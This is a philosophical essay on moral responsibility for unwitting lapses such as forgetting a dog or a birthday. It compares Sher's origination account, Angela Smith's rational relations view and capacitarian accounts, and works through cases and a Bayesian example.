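A state can be characteristic of a person even if it has never caused harm before, and it can explain why a thought did not occur to her. Alessandra cares deeply about her children and tends to concentrate hard on whatever she is dealing with, and both facts shape how she thinks on ordinary days. At the school, her concern for the children made the dispute feel urgent, and her concentration kept her mind on it for hours. Remembering the dog would have sent her back to the van, but her absorption in the dispute left no room for that thought.

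None of the traits in this explanation is a flaw, since concern for one's children is admirable and concentration is often useful. Sher can therefore treat the forgetting as Alessandra's own without attributing it to a vice. His account allows a good person to be blamed for a lapse, which Hume's does not.

### From origin to blame

It does not yet follow that Alessandra deserves blame. Sher's argument for that compares her with someone who knowingly does wrong, and runs roughly as follows:

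1. Awareness that an act is wrong helps to make a person blameworthy because it makes the wrong her own.
2. Origination in her constitutive psychology also makes an unwitting wrong the agent's own, if her failure to notice it was substandard.
3. So an unwitting wrong of this kind can also make a person blameworthy.

The argument is attractive because it treats knowing and unwitting wrongs alike. Someone who knowingly leaves a dog in a hot van acts on her beliefs and values, which are hers whether or not she chose them. If those beliefs and values can connect her to her actions, it would be odd if the rest of her psychology could not.

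But awareness may do more than make a wrong the agent's own. It also gives her a chance to avoid the wrong, and if she goes ahead, it shows that she was willing to do it. A woman who sees the heat and leaves the dog anyway has rejected a reason to turn back that Alessandra also had but never considered. So a volitionist can agree with Sher that the lapse is Alessandra's own and still excuse her, since awareness could be necessary for blame even if both wrongs belong equally to the people who did them.

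### Causes that are not reasons

Angela Smith objects that a causal link is the wrong kind. She holds that people are responsible for what is rationally connected to their judgments, so that others can ask them to justify it. Alessandra's concern for her children caused her to forget the dog, but it was not a reason to forget, and she never took it to be one.

Suppose that worrying about her children gives Alessandra a migraine so violent that she forgets everything else. A constitutive state has still caused her to forget, but hardly anyone would call the forgetting her own in the sense that matters for responsibility. Sher can answer that her constitutive states must work in the usual way, by directing her attention. This handles the migraine case but not Smith's objection to the ordinary case, where the concern is still only a cause of the lapse.

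Benchimol cites Smith, his dissertation supervisor, in objecting that Sher's theory leaves out the agent herself. The theory connects an act to some of the agent's mental states, and the question is why that should connect the act to her. Sher would answer that she consists largely of those states, because they make her reasoning possible. But not every cause of her reasoning is part of her. Her teachers, for example, also helped shape how she reasons. Her habits of attention, unlike her teachers, are inside her, but it isn't obvious why that should make her blameworthy for their effects.

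Benchimol also argues that Sher cannot explain how blame for an act extends to the person. He supplies a psychology for Father Poteet, who misjudged a gap in the traffic. Poteet trusts his split-second decisions and gets nervous when his deliberations become complicated. He also believes that assertive driving is safer, because he has heard of many accidents caused by timid drivers. These states lead him to pull out in front of the truck, but none of them is bad in itself. Benchimol thinks that blaming Poteet should mean seeing something in him that reflects badly on him, but on Sher's account it means only that faultless states caused a bad decision.

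Sher can reply that his account was meant to avoid requiring a bad trait. Poteet's decision was bad and it came from Poteet, and in Sher's view that is enough to extend the criticism to Poteet himself. Benchimol's demand would also excuse anyone whose lapse came from harmless traits, including Alessandra if Benchimol could find nothing wrong with her. But his objection is partly fair, because people ordinarily resent the attitude behind a wrong act, and Sher has not said what they resent when the attitudes were all harmless.

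Matthew Talbert, who thinks blame depends on the attitudes that conduct expresses, has a related worry. In "Unwitting Behavior and Responsibility" (2011), his review of *Who Knew?*, he agrees with many of Sher's conclusions but suspects that the account may justify only a relatively superficial form of responsibility. Suppose a proofreader misses an error because she reads fast. The mistake is hers, not the printer's, and it counts against her work, but nobody need resent her for it. Origination seems well suited to explaining this sort of responsibility. Resentment appears to require something more, and a dog's suffering does not obviously supply it, because the harm shows how serious the lapse was but not the agent's attitude towards it.

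### Is origination a kind of control?

Sher once thought that causation by the agent's own psychology could satisfy the control requirement, which he later replaced with origination. One of his examples in "Out of Control" (2006) was Ryland, who is too self-absorbed to notice that her anecdote is hurting some of her listeners. Her self-absorption explains why she does not notice, so Sher concluded that she has the relevant control over what she says.

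Levy (2007), in *Restoring Control*, rejected this. Ryland controls her speech in the sense that she chooses her words, but people blame her for failing to see that her words hurt, and she had no control over that failure. Explaining why she failed to see it only explains why she lacked control. Levy allows that unconscious mental states might control behaviour, but only if they guide it by representing something. Alessandra did not have the dog in mind at any level that affected what she did, so no thought of the dog could have guided her.

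This argument seems decisive against the claim about control. In his reply, *Who's in Charge Here?*, Sher (2008) conceded that the word "control" was awkward but defended the thought behind it, that people care about control partly because it lets them trace conduct to the agent and not to her circumstances. Origination also traces conduct to the agent, so it provides at least part of what people value in control.

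Levy also thought that once Sher gave up the control requirement, his view was a form of attributionism, like Angela Smith's. He read Sher as holding that Alessandra would have remembered the dog if she had cared about it more. Sher denied that he was an attributionist, and his later explanation of the case supports him. Attributionists look for an attitude towards the dog that explains why she forgot it, whereas Sher needs only some part of her normal psychology to explain it, such as her love for her children.

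Levy also argues that even an agent's own psychology is not enough to make her responsible. He compares Eileen and Eleanor, two committed anti-racists with the same psychology. Both grew up in a racist society and show a slight preference for white faces on a test of unconscious associations. They work hard against this preference and normally keep it from affecting how they treat people, but this takes attention. One day Eileen is tired or distracted through no fault of her own, and her behaviour reflects the bias. Levy concludes that she is not responsible, because only bad luck separates her from Eleanor.

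By itself, the appeal to luck would also excuse people who are to blame. A corrupt official who takes a bribe may differ from an equally corrupt colleague only in having been offered it, and he is still to blame for taking it. Levy can answer that the official chose to take the bribe, but then Eileen is excused by her lack of choice rather than by luck, and Sher denies that responsibility requires choice.

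Eileen is still a problem for Sher. If her bias belongs to her constitutive psychology, origination connects her to an act she has spent years trying to prevent. If the bias is excluded because she rejects and usually overrides it, Sher needs a reason not to exclude Alessandra's powers of concentration as well. Alessandra may not want to be someone who forgets the dog when she is absorbed in something else, but she has never had occasion to fight the tendency.

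### Henrietta and Carla

Benchimol argues from two cases of his own that origination picks out the wrong acts. Henrietta, an office manager at an elementary school, has never cheated anyone or even wondered whether the rules she follows are worth following. While waiting to enter a parking garage, she suddenly realises she could slip through the gate behind the car in front without paying. She thinks about it for a few moments, feels excited and does it. Afterwards, she wonders what came over her.

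Henrietta is plainly responsible for her decision, since she acted on her own, thought it over and knew that she was breaking a rule. But the states behind the decision do not regularly contribute to her thinking, so Benchimol concludes that Sher must deny that she is responsible. The objection works against a theory that makes regular, constitutive states necessary for all responsibility, which is how Benchimol understands Sher.

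The objection does not work against the condition in *Who Knew?*, under which conscious awareness that an act is wrong is enough if the act is voluntary, because Henrietta had that awareness. But if Sher accepts that a passing impulse can be Henrietta's own because she was aware of what she was doing, then origination makes a blameworthy act the agent's own only when awareness is missing.

Carla has severe agoraphobia and misses her daughter's wedding because she cannot bring herself to leave the house. On some days she manages to get to a crowded supermarket, but her success does not depend on how much she wants or needs to go. Her fear shapes how she thinks and deliberates every day, so it seems to be part of her constitutive psychology, and it caused her to miss the wedding. Benchimol thinks Sher must therefore hold her responsible, although her failure came from a compulsion and was not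 up to her.

Carla's case does not refute the condition in *Who Knew?* either, because the condition covers only people who meet the other requirements for responsibility, including voluntariness, and she does not. She also knows that she is missing the wedding, so she is not an unwitting wrongdoer. Even so, her case shows that a state can be a settled part of someone's mental life without making them responsible for what it causes. To excuse Carla, Sher has to appeal to something other than origination.

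Benchimol could also adapt the case. Suppose an anxiety disorder fills a man's mind with fears about his own safety, and he forgets to collect his daughter from school. He does not know that he is leaving her there, and his fears are as much a part of his normal thinking as Alessandra's concentration is of hers. To excuse him, Sher would have to say that he could not have remembered. Whether he is excused then depends on his abilities, and origination does not help with the difficult question of what someone could have noticed.

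### Character or capacity

These cases help explain why writers classify Sher so differently. Benchimol calls his theory character-based because it descends from Hume's. Caruso groups him with Nomy Arpaly and Angela Smith, who also deny that responsibility requires consciousness. Others count him among the capacitarians, who hold that an unaware agent can be blameworthy when she should and could have been aware. Sher's condition has elements of both approaches, since it requires that the lapse come from the agent's own psychology and that she could have done better.

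Most capacitarians, however, think that the unused ability itself makes the agent blameworthy. For Sher, the ability helps determine what morality could require of her, and origination connects her to her failure to do it. He explains blame as a character theorist, but most of the lapses he blames people for are ones a capacitarian would pick out.

The legal philosophers Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd treat these explanations separately in *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011), which examines five theories of why negligence can be blameworthy. Negligence is the law's term for unreasonable risk-taking, often without awareness of the risk. One theory appeals to an unexercised capacity to notice the risk, and another to a flawed use of the reasoning capacities "that make one the person one is". The others appeal to a defect of character, to earlier fault in acquiring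 or keeping that defect, and to a deliberate breach of rules about known precautions. Moore and Hurd think each theory can justify blame in some cases of negligence, but none can do so in all.

Their theory of the capacities that make someone the person she is sounds much like origination, so this challenges Sher's claim to have found a general explanation. He could accept that some careless people are not blameworthy, since he never held that creating an unreasonable risk is enough for blame. The harder question is whether origination explains the cases where blame does seem right.

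Moore's earlier work gives one reason to doubt Sher's account. *Reluctant Pluralist* (Simons 2015) explains that Moore once rejected character theories of negligence because a careless act can be a single slip, and because even habitual carelessness can come from awkwardness or stupidity rather than bad character. Sher escapes both criticisms, since his constitutive states need not be bad and need not have caused any earlier slip. But Moore also observed that people blame others for carelessness whatever its cause. If that is true, people who blame are not looking for the origin Sher describes. Moore came to think that an unexercised capacity could make a negligent person somewhat blameworthy, though much less so than someone who knowingly does wrong.

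Sher and the capacitarians disagree when the agent could have noticed but something other than her normal psychology kept her from doing so. Suppose Alessandra forgot the dog because she had a mild fever, though she was still capable of remembering. A capacitarian can still blame her, perhaps a little less than usual. Sher seems bound to excuse her, because the fever is not part of what makes her the person she is. He could say that her usual habits of attention also contributed to the lapse. But if a contribution is enough, almost any lapse would pass his test, since some ordinary belief or habit helps to produce nearly everything a person does or fails to do.

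## Angela Smith's account: lapses and what a person judges important

Angela Smith proposes a narrower connection between a lapse and the person than Sher does. She holds that people are responsible for a lapse when it reflects what they judge important.

In "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005), Smith describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. When she realised, she thought she owed the friend an apology. She hadn't thought of the birthday at all, so she had not decided to ignore it. If volitionists are right, she had nothing to apologise for unless an earlier choice of hers led her to forget. Smith thinks she did owe an apology, because people tend to remember what matters to them. Her forgetting raised the question of how much her friend mattered to her, which the friend was entitled to ask.

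Levy replied that Smith is responsible for forgetting only if it was reasonable to expect her to have done something earlier that would have made her more likely to remember. Smith's *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (2008) answers that friends expect each other to remember birthdays, not merely to take steps that make remembering more likely. Smith adds that Levy's condition threatens a regress, because she might have forgotten to take those steps too, and Levy would then have to ask whether she could have done something to remember them.

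The regress should not trouble a volitionist, who will say that sometimes there is no earlier fault and the person then has an excuse. The remark about what friends expect is the better reply, but a volitionist can agree that friends expect this and still deny that they may blame each other for forgetting. Smith therefore needs an argument that blame does not require choice, and hers draws on an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

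### Scanlon's judgment-sensitive attitudes

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon rejects the theory that the point of praise and blame is to influence behaviour. As Benchimol explains, he thinks that to blame someone is to claim that she ignored or flouted a requirement that comes from another person's standing as someone she owes a justification. If so, blame makes sense only for things that can show how much weight she gives to moral reasons. Movements during an epileptic seizure cannot show that, and it would make no sense to ask someone why she thought it a good idea to move that way.

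Scanlon thinks people are responsible for their judgment-sensitive attitudes and for whatever reflects them. An attitude is judgment-sensitive if an ideally rational person would have it whenever she judged that there was sufficient reason for it, and would lose it when she judged that there was not. Beliefs, intentions, hopes, fears, admiration and contempt are judgment-sensitive. For example, an ideally rational person who learns that a dog is harmless stops being afraid of it. Pain is not, since even an ideally rational person cannot get rid of a headache by judging that there is no reason to have one.

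The definition describes an ideal person because real people often keep attitudes that they judge to be unfounded. A man may stay angry for days after learning that the insult he was angry about was a misunderstanding. His anger is still judgment-sensitive, because anger is the kind of attitude people have reasons for, and a friend can point out that he no longer has any. A judgment-sensitive attitude also does not have to come from a conscious judgment. Scanlon's class therefore includes many attitudes that people do not choose.

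### The rational relations view

Smith calls her version of this idea the rational relations view. It holds that a person is morally responsible for something if and only if it reflects her rational judgment, so that others could in principle reasonably ask her to justify it. The words "in principle" allow for cases where nobody is in a position to ask. Smith is responsible for forgetting the birthday even though a stranger has no right to demand an explanation.

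A person is responsible in this sense if others can assess her morally on the basis of what she did or felt, whether the assessment is good, bad or neutral. To be blameworthy, she must also have violated a moral norm that reasonable people could be expected to accept. Smith allows that what a person could have known affects whether she is blameworthy, but not whether she is responsible. If John presses an unlabelled button to turn on a light but starts the treadmill instead, he is responsible for pressing it, since others can ask him why he did. He is not to blame, because he violated no norm that a reasonable person would have recognised as applying.

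A person's attitude is judgment-dependent if it reflects her judgments about what reasons she has and generally changes when they change. The judgments may be hasty, mistaken or incomplete, and she need not know that she holds them. Benchimol quotes Smith's example of someone who discovers only when choosing a career that she values the freedom of academic life above a lawyer's pay. Smith also describes these judgments as fairly stable tendencies to regard certain things as important. This matters for lapses because someone who forgets a birthday has hardly made a judgment about it that day, but she may well have a standing sense of how much birthdays and friends matter.

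Smith includes what people notice and what occurs to them because she thinks these depend on such tendencies. She borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a man discussing how to deal with business rivals says that of course they could have the rivals killed, but they should rule this out from the start. If he were fully committed to the judgment that killing people is not an acceptable way to get ahead, the idea should not have come up as a serious option. Benchimol adds gentler examples. His best friend, a graphic designer, notices the typefaces on menus. Benchimol himself has loved aircraft since childhood, and on a walk he once noticed a passing jet that his companion had presumably heard but not registered.

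The view excludes things that rest on no judgment. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, gives height and heartbeat as examples. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can only be asking for an explanation, because nobody has reasons for being short. A sneeze or a headache is also excluded, because the person has no reasons for it that she could defend. Lack of choice is not the reason for the exclusion, since she did not choose to forget the birthday either.

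In her dissertation, *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility*, Smith holds that this connection to judgment makes a mental state "ours" for the purposes of moral assessment. Sher's theory uses origination for the same purpose, but that test also admits Alessandra's powers of concentration and many other things that she could not defend or give up in response to reasons. Smith's narrower test better explains why people ask someone who forgets, "How could you?" It also requires her to find a judgment behind every lapse for which she holds someone responsible.

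### Why choice is not the boundary

Smith's argument against volitionism begins with how people criticise one another. They ask "How could you have forgotten our anniversary?", or why someone is so angry over a minor slight, or what he finds funny about a cruel joke. Trakas, in *Mnemonic agency?*, likewise observes that people commonly blame those who forget or misremember, at least in Western societies. Smith also cites a scene in E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry has driven his wife Margaret's sister from the house for taking a lover, although Margaret once forgave him for having a mistress. Margaret blames him for failing to see the connection between the two affairs, a failure he did not choose.

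A volitionist can say that it is fair to criticize someone for a failing such as being unforgiving only when the failing comes from an earlier bad choice. Smith replies that people who call someone unforgiving are responding to a judgment contained in her attitude, for instance that she deserves more leniency than others do. They want her to reconsider that judgment and are not making a claim about her past. This seems right as a description of what they are doing, since people seldom ask how someone became a hypocrite before objecting to his hypocrisy.

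Smith next asks how moral criticism differs from an unwelcome description. As a child, she was mortified when she failed a hearing test at school, but nobody was accusing her of anything. A person who is told that she is ugly may be hurt, but she will not try to justify her looks. But if someone calls her selfish, she must explain herself or admit that she gave too little weight to other people's needs. Smith concludes that moral criticism includes an implicit demand for justification.

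It makes sense to demand that a person justify something only if it rests on their judgment about reasons. Voluntary actions do, and so do most beliefs, desires and emotions. So if being responsible for something means being open to criticism that demands a justification, people are responsible for exactly those things that rest on their judgment, which include more than their choices.

One objection is that people cannot comply with a demand to change an attitude they do not control. Smith answers that although a person cannot change an attitude simply by willing it, she can re-examine her grounds for it, and the attitude usually changes if she finds them faulty. This is a good answer for resentment or contempt, but it does less for a forgotten birthday, which is past by the time anyone complains. The friend can still ask whoever forgot it to take the friendship more seriously.

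R. Jay Wallace objects that people can be asked to justify many things without anyone blaming them. Critics may tell a philosopher that his views on causation are unjustified, but this is very different from blaming him for supporting racist hiring. Smith thinks the difference lies in the subject matter. If his unjustified belief were that women and black people are inferior, criticism of it would be just as severe as criticism of the hiring. On her account, people are responsible for what they can be asked to justify, and criticism of them becomes moral when the failing concerns what people owe one another.

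Smith's answer deals well with the hiker who forgets to bring water, a difficult case for Sher. The hiker is responsible for her imprudence and can reproach herself for it, but she has not failed anyone else, so others have no reason to resent her.

Smith's argument is weakest where it equates responsibility with being open to a demand for justification. Volitionists can agree that Henry ought to reconsider his attitude and still say that blaming him requires more, such as a fair chance to have judged better. They object that responsibility without such a chance is shallow. Smith has shown that people are answerable for more than their choices, which is a substantial result, but a volitionist need not accept that being answerable is enough for blame.

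### From attitudes to omissions

The argument fits attitudes better than lapses. A contemptuous person can say why she holds someone in contempt, but nobody forgets a birthday for a reason. Smith objected to Sher that Alessandra's concern for her children caused her to forget the dog but was not her reason for forgetting it. The same is true of whatever made Smith forget her friend's birthday.

Benchimol thinks that Smith is responsible for forgetting the birthday but that she has not explained how forgetting can reflect a judgment. The connection is easy to see in intentional acts, since nobody can intend to clean the house without seeing some reason to do it, but an unwitting omission involves no such intention. In one of his examples, Lina has promised to water her neighbour's gardenia by nine in the morning, but she is still asleep at ten to ten. Nothing in her mind while she slept can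 be the judgment that her omission reflects.

Benchimol solves this by looking for an earlier failure of awareness. Lina went to bed without thinking of her promise, so she did not set an alarm. If she had sincerely judged the promise important, it should have occurred to her at some suitable point. The fact that it did not is evidence, though not proof, that she thought it mattered little. Benchimol concludes that a person is responsible for an unwitting omission if and only if it involves a failure of awareness that is evidence of what she judges important.

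Other facts can cancel this evidence. Perhaps Lina had just come home exhausted from the hospital, where her best friend lay unconscious after a car accident, or perhaps someone had secretly drugged her. In either case, her failure to think of the gardenia would give her neighbour little or no evidence of how seriously she takes her promises. Benchimol also describes Yolanda, who drives past several stop signs because she is absorbed in a phone call. Her failure to notice them may reflect an implicit judgment that the conversation matters more, for the moment, than driving carefully. If trees had hidden the signs, it would reflect no judgment of hers.

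The case of Mikael, who forgot his anniversary after sensibly putting off booking a table, shows an advantage of this account over tracing. Benchimol doesn't have to find fault with that earlier decision and can ask what the forgetting shows. When the day is almost over, Mikael's partner Sunna keeps asking him how he could have forgotten, and she feels worse when he says he didn't mean to. That makes sense if she is asking how much the anniversary matters to him.

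But Benchimol says only that Mikael can be blameworthy if his forgetting reflects a bad judgment, not that it does. He is right to be cautious, because Mikael had thought of the anniversary the day before and meant to do something about it, which is also evidence of what he cares about.

Benchimol also defends the account against Levy's claim that people do not control what they are unaware of. Drivers flick the turn signal and keep their distance from the car in front without thinking about it, and it would be odd to deny that they control these movements. He calls this rational control, since the movements depend on the driver's judgments about safe driving, which she could revise if she saw reason to. In his view, Yolanda had this control over her failure to notice the signs, because she would have noticed them if she had judged safe driving more important than her call.

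Benchimol's comparison with the turn signal helps less than he thinks. Someone who signals without thinking is still guided by her knowledge that she is about to turn. Yolanda had no idea that she was approaching a stop sign, so nothing about the sign could guide her. Benchimol has shown that her failure depended on her priorities. That relation is weaker than control, but it may be all that Smith's view requires.

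The idea that lapses are evidence of a person's judgments faces a further difficulty. If a man blushes after telling a joke, his blush suggests that he judges the joke was in bad taste, and he would not have blushed otherwise. Yet nobody would hold him responsible for the blush. It seems that a response can reveal a judgment, and depend on it, without being something the person has to justify. Benchimol can reply that the criticism in these cases is really of the judgment, and he does locate the responsibility there. But then the forgetting matters mainly as a sign of the judgment, much as Hume thought that bad acts matter as signs of bad character.

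This makes it hard to explain why the lapse itself should count. Benchimol objects that volitionists must blame a person who decides not to set a reminder just as much if she happens to remember the birthday as if she forgets it. His own view faces a similar problem. Suppose two people care equally little about a friend's birthday, but one happens to glance at a calendar and sends a card. They have made the same judgment, so they seem equally open to criticism, but only the one who forgot owes an apology. Benchimol could reply that only she has let her friend down. That is surely true, but it means blame for a lapse depends on more than the judgment behind it.

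### Attitudes that a person disowns

Smith also has to account for people whose reactions conflict with their sincere beliefs. One of her examples is a man who fears spiders but sincerely says they are not dangerous. She thinks his fear reflects a judgment that they are. He therefore holds two judgments that cannot both be correct, and others can ask him to reconsider them. Benchimol similarly concludes from his own unease at every bump on a flight that he implicitly judges flying to be somewhat dangerous, whatever he says on reflection.

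The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people also hold this man responsible for being irrational, and that Smith cannot explain why. His irrationality consists in having the fear and the belief together, and he surely doesn't judge that it is good to have conflicting attitudes. Smith replies that the man is responsible for his irrationality just because he is responsible for each of the two attitudes. Similarly, if we agree that a woman is responsible for her contempt for nonwhite people and her refusal to hire them, it makes little sense to ask whether she is also responsible for her racism. This reply is persuasive if the fear really does contain a judgment.

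Shoemaker doubts that all such attitudes rest on judgments a person could be asked to defend. He describes a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. He thinks her love is part of who she is but rests on no such judgment. Smith answers that a mother who gave the same son up for adoption at birth and never saw him again would presumably not feel this way. On Smith's view, the mother's love responds to their shared history, which gives her reasons for it. Smith admits that this reply is unsatisfying and that she sees no way to settle the matter by examples. Her example shows that love varies with shared history, but love would vary in this way even if the history only caused it, and Smith herself insists that a cause need not be a reason.

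Phobias are a special difficulty for Smith's account. She says she never meant the man with the spiders to have a genuine phobia, and that people are not responsible for phobic attitudes. But a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who fears contamination does seem to judge that ordinary objects are dangerous, so it is not obvious why that person should be exempt from responsibility. Smith calls this a serious concern and only outlines a reply, which would be to show that such fears lack the necessary connection to the person's judgments.

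Benchimol's treatment of Carla, whose agoraphobia kept her from her daughter's wedding, suggests an answer. Carla would have missed the wedding whatever she had judged important, so her absence does not reflect her judgments. This test gives the right result for Carla but is harder to apply to the man with the spiders, because his fear also persists although he sincerely denies that they are dangerous. The difference may be one of degree. Perhaps he would calm down if someone identified the spider as a harmless species, whereas a phobic person would not.

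Implicit bias matters more morally because other people suffer from it. Smith imagines a woman with consciously egalitarian views who nevertheless finds herself taking a person's race as a reason not to trust or hire that person. Smith thinks it still makes perfect sense to ask the woman to justify these reactions, since "a person's explicitly avowed beliefs do not settle the question" of what she treats as a reason. In Smith's view, the woman's reactions reveal a judgment, and she is answerable for it even though she disowns it.

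Disowning an attitude doesn't generally remove responsibility for acting on it. Garrath Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, gives the example of a person who wishes he did not want to spite a former lover. If he acts on his jealousy anyway, he is still responsible, and he may well have persuaded himself that his interference is legitimate concern.

Bias can also produce lapses. Trakas describes someone deciding on a promotion who forgets the mistakes of the default male candidate, along with the accomplishments of women, Black employees and other minorities. He need not intend this, and he may sincerely believe he is judging on merit. Smith's view explains well why the candidates he passes over could resent him. What he remembers plausibly reflects whose work he takes seriously, and he should reconsider that judgment.

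Whether quick reactions contain judgments is partly a question for psychology. Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often react first and find their moral reasons afterwards. Smith thinks her view is compatible with this, because Haidt does not deny that the quick reactions may embody unconscious appraisals. In 2012, she did not think experiments had settled this.

Smith accepts that some thoughts reveal no judgment. Suppose hypnosis makes a man think "Jones is evil" whenever the phone rings, although Jones is his best friend and the thought baffles him each time. She says he isn't to blame for the thought, because it doesn't reflect his own assessment of reasons and asking him to defend it would make no sense.

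Levy's Eileen, who has worked for years against a slight preference for white faces, falls between this man and the woman with egalitarian views. If on a tired day she doubts a black colleague's word and looks for holes in his story, she is treating his race as a reason, and Smith would hold her answerable. If the preference only makes her link white faces with pleasant words a little faster, it is more like the hypnotised man's thought. A test of unconscious associations does not show which is true of her.

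Even if Eileen's bias does contain a judgment, she has already reconsidered and rejected that judgment, as her critics would ask, and the bias remains. It is judgment-sensitive only in Scanlon's ideal sense, since an ideally rational person would have lost it by now. Levy objects that what would happen in an ideal person does not show that the actual person has any control. Benchimol replies that Eileen's difficulty in changing may affect how much blame she deserves, and that if she could do nothing at all about the attitude, it might not be judgment-sensitive after all. This reply is sensible, but it makes the limits of responsibility depend partly on what Eileen can change, and Smith aimed to draw those limits by judgment instead of control.

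## Lapses that show no lack of concern

Angela Smith explains blame for a lapse by the judgment it reflects, so her account is hardest to apply to people who forget what they care about most. In *Responsibility for Forgetting*, Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019) describe a father in Texas who had to take his small daughter to daycare one summer morning because his wife had an early meeting. He forgot to drop her off, and she died after several hours in the hot car. They report an average of 37 such deaths a year in the United States since 1998. Often the parent is rushing to work and doesn't usually have the child in the car. Few people would conclude that these parents did not love their children.

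Some philosophers think nobody should blame people like this father. Smith and others reply that a lapse may show too little concern even in someone who cares a great deal. Capacitarians blame people who forget, however much they cared, because they should and could have remembered.

### No ill will, no blame

The argument for excusing people whose lapses show no lack of concern goes back to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson observed that people resent others for showing them ill will or indifference. According to Randolph Clarke's *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, Matthew Talbert builds on this by arguing that if someone showed neither, it isn't fitting to resent her, and so she doesn't deserve blame.

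Chandra Sripada reaches a similar conclusion about a grandmother who hears the date mentioned while playing cards but doesn't remember that it is her grandson's birthday. She doesn't ring him as she has in other years, and he is sad. Sripada thinks she is not responsible for forgetting, because the omission reflected nothing of who she is. She would no doubt apologise, as Smith did to her friend, but people also apologise for things that were not their fault. Bernard Williams's imagined lorry driver, who blamelessly hits and kills a child, would surely apologise to the parents.

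Still, many people do blame Alessandra, who forgot her dog in the van. Talbert (2017), in *Omission and Attribution Error*, and Neil Levy each explain this with an error theory, an account of why people commonly make a false judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think people see the harm, wrongly infer that the person cared too little, and blame her for that. If they are right, the reactions to cases like Alessandra's are much weaker evidence against volitionism.

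### What one lapse can show

Smith can deny that people who care deeply about someone always care enough. A man can love his friend and still neglect the friendship for work. Gunnar Björnsson also thinks that failures to notice or remember can be blameworthy when they result from caring too little. Roughly, he holds that a person is to blame for something bad when her caring less than others could rightly demand explains it in a normal sort of way. Caring about someone includes a tendency to keep her in mind, so a person can have strong feelings for someone and still not care enough.

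An invented example helps to show how much anyone can learn from a single lapse. Suppose that one friend in ten cares little about the friendship. Friends who care little forget a birthday 40% of the time, and friends who care forget it 5% of the time. Among 1,000 friends, 100 care little, and 40 of them forget. The other 900 care, and 45 of them forget. So of the 85 who forget, 40 care little, which is about 47%. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

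(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.085 ≈ 0.47

One lapse raises the chance that the friend cares little from 10% to 47%, so it is still slightly more likely that she cares. A second, independent lapse raises it to about 88%. Each lapse is eight times as likely from a friend who cares little, so the odds that she cares little go from 1:9 to 8:9 to 64:9.

The calculation for two lapses assumes that they have separate causes. If the friend forgot two years running because of the same long illness, the second lapse adds little evidence that she doesn't care. Remembered birthdays are evidence that she does. If she remembered four before forgetting the fifth, the chance that she cares little is only about 12%, close to the initial estimate. This is why people who know someone well often dismiss a lapse that would offend a new acquaintance.

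The results also depend heavily on the invented 40% and 5%. Parents who forget a child in the car seem to do so because an old routine took over. If that can happen almost as easily to a devoted parent as to an indifferent one, the lapse is hardly evidence of indifference. But people who care usually take more trouble to remember when they know a lot depends on it, so forgetting something obviously important can be stronger evidence than forgetting a birthday.

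A lapse can be evidence of an attitude without expressing it. It is evidence that someone cares little if it makes this more likely, but it expresses her lack of concern only if that lack of concern helps to explain why she forgot. Suppose that someone who cares little about a friend has a concussion the day before the friend's birthday, and that the concussion would have made her forget it however much she cared. People who don't know about the concussion have the usual evidence that she cares little, and they are right, but her forgetting does not express her lack of concern. A lapse can also express an attitude that hardly anyone would suspect, as when someone who has never missed a friend's birthday forgets one because she has lost interest in the friendship.

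This is a difficulty for Benchimol, who holds people responsible for lapses that are evidence of what they judge important. Without further information, the lapses of the 45 caring friends are as much evidence of indifference as those of the 40 who care little. He can rightly reply that fuller evidence would clear the 45. But it would do so by showing that something other than indifference explains their lapses, so responsibility ultimately depends on whether a lapse expresses indifference.

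Smith's version is closer to this, since she requires a lapse to reflect the person's judgment. A 47% chance of indifference is also a good reason to ask a friend "How could you forget?" but not to resent her before she answers. The difficulty arises if the friend cares very much and forgot the date because of a crisis at work. Smith can accept this and withdraw the criticism, or she can say that the friend gave the crisis too much weight that day. The second reply may be true, but a critic could say the same of nearly every lapse. If any lapse proves too little concern at the moment it happens, lack of concern no longer explains why the lapse is blameworthy. So Smith should probably grant that, on her account, some lapses by people who care are not blameworthy.

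### The capacity to remember

Capacitarians can use Sripada's description of the grandmother to reach the opposite conclusion, that she is blameworthy, because she had the ability to remember her grandson's birthday, nothing extraordinary stopped her, and she forgot. Capacitarians disagree about what this ability is and how it makes her blameworthy.

Clarke's example of Carol resembles that of Frank and his stove. One morning she forgets to turn off a hot plate, which starts a fire that destroys the apartment, including her roommates' belongings. She is considerate, is not generally forgetful, and always means to turn it off. Clarke thinks she had the capacity to remember, because she routinely does remember and nothing unusual happened that morning. Something must explain why she forgot, but Clarke points out that a cause can keep a person from doing something without making her unable to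 do it. An attractive offer may cause someone to stay at a party, though she could have left.

Clarke calls remembering and noticing mental powers and denies that they are mere events that happen to people, though people don't do them intentionally. He thinks that a person who fails to use these powers has failed to do something she was capable of. Remembering and noticing can also depend on intentional acts. In another of his examples, Bob lets his eight-year-old son walk the dog alone, not recalling that it has behaved aggressively before, and the dog bites a neighbour. Even if the memory did not come to him unprompted, Bob could have stopped to ask himself whether the boy could manage the dog.

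Clarke limits when people can be blamed for such lapses. In one example, Ann drives through a stop sign while thinking about a problem at work, and kills a passenger in another car. If she had just had a stroke, or if a shrub had hidden the sign, she would have lacked the capacity to notice it. If a meteorite had exploded in front of her, she might have kept that capacity and still had an excuse. Since she was only absorbed in thoughts about work, Clarke thinks it was reasonable to expect her to see the sign.

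Clarke's reliance on what people normally manage has the same weakness as Sher's range of alternative situations. Clarke answers that we may assume that someone has such capacities unless there is a special reason to doubt it. This is fair for Carol, whose morning was ordinary as far as anyone can tell, but the doubt seems serious for a parent whose routine has changed.

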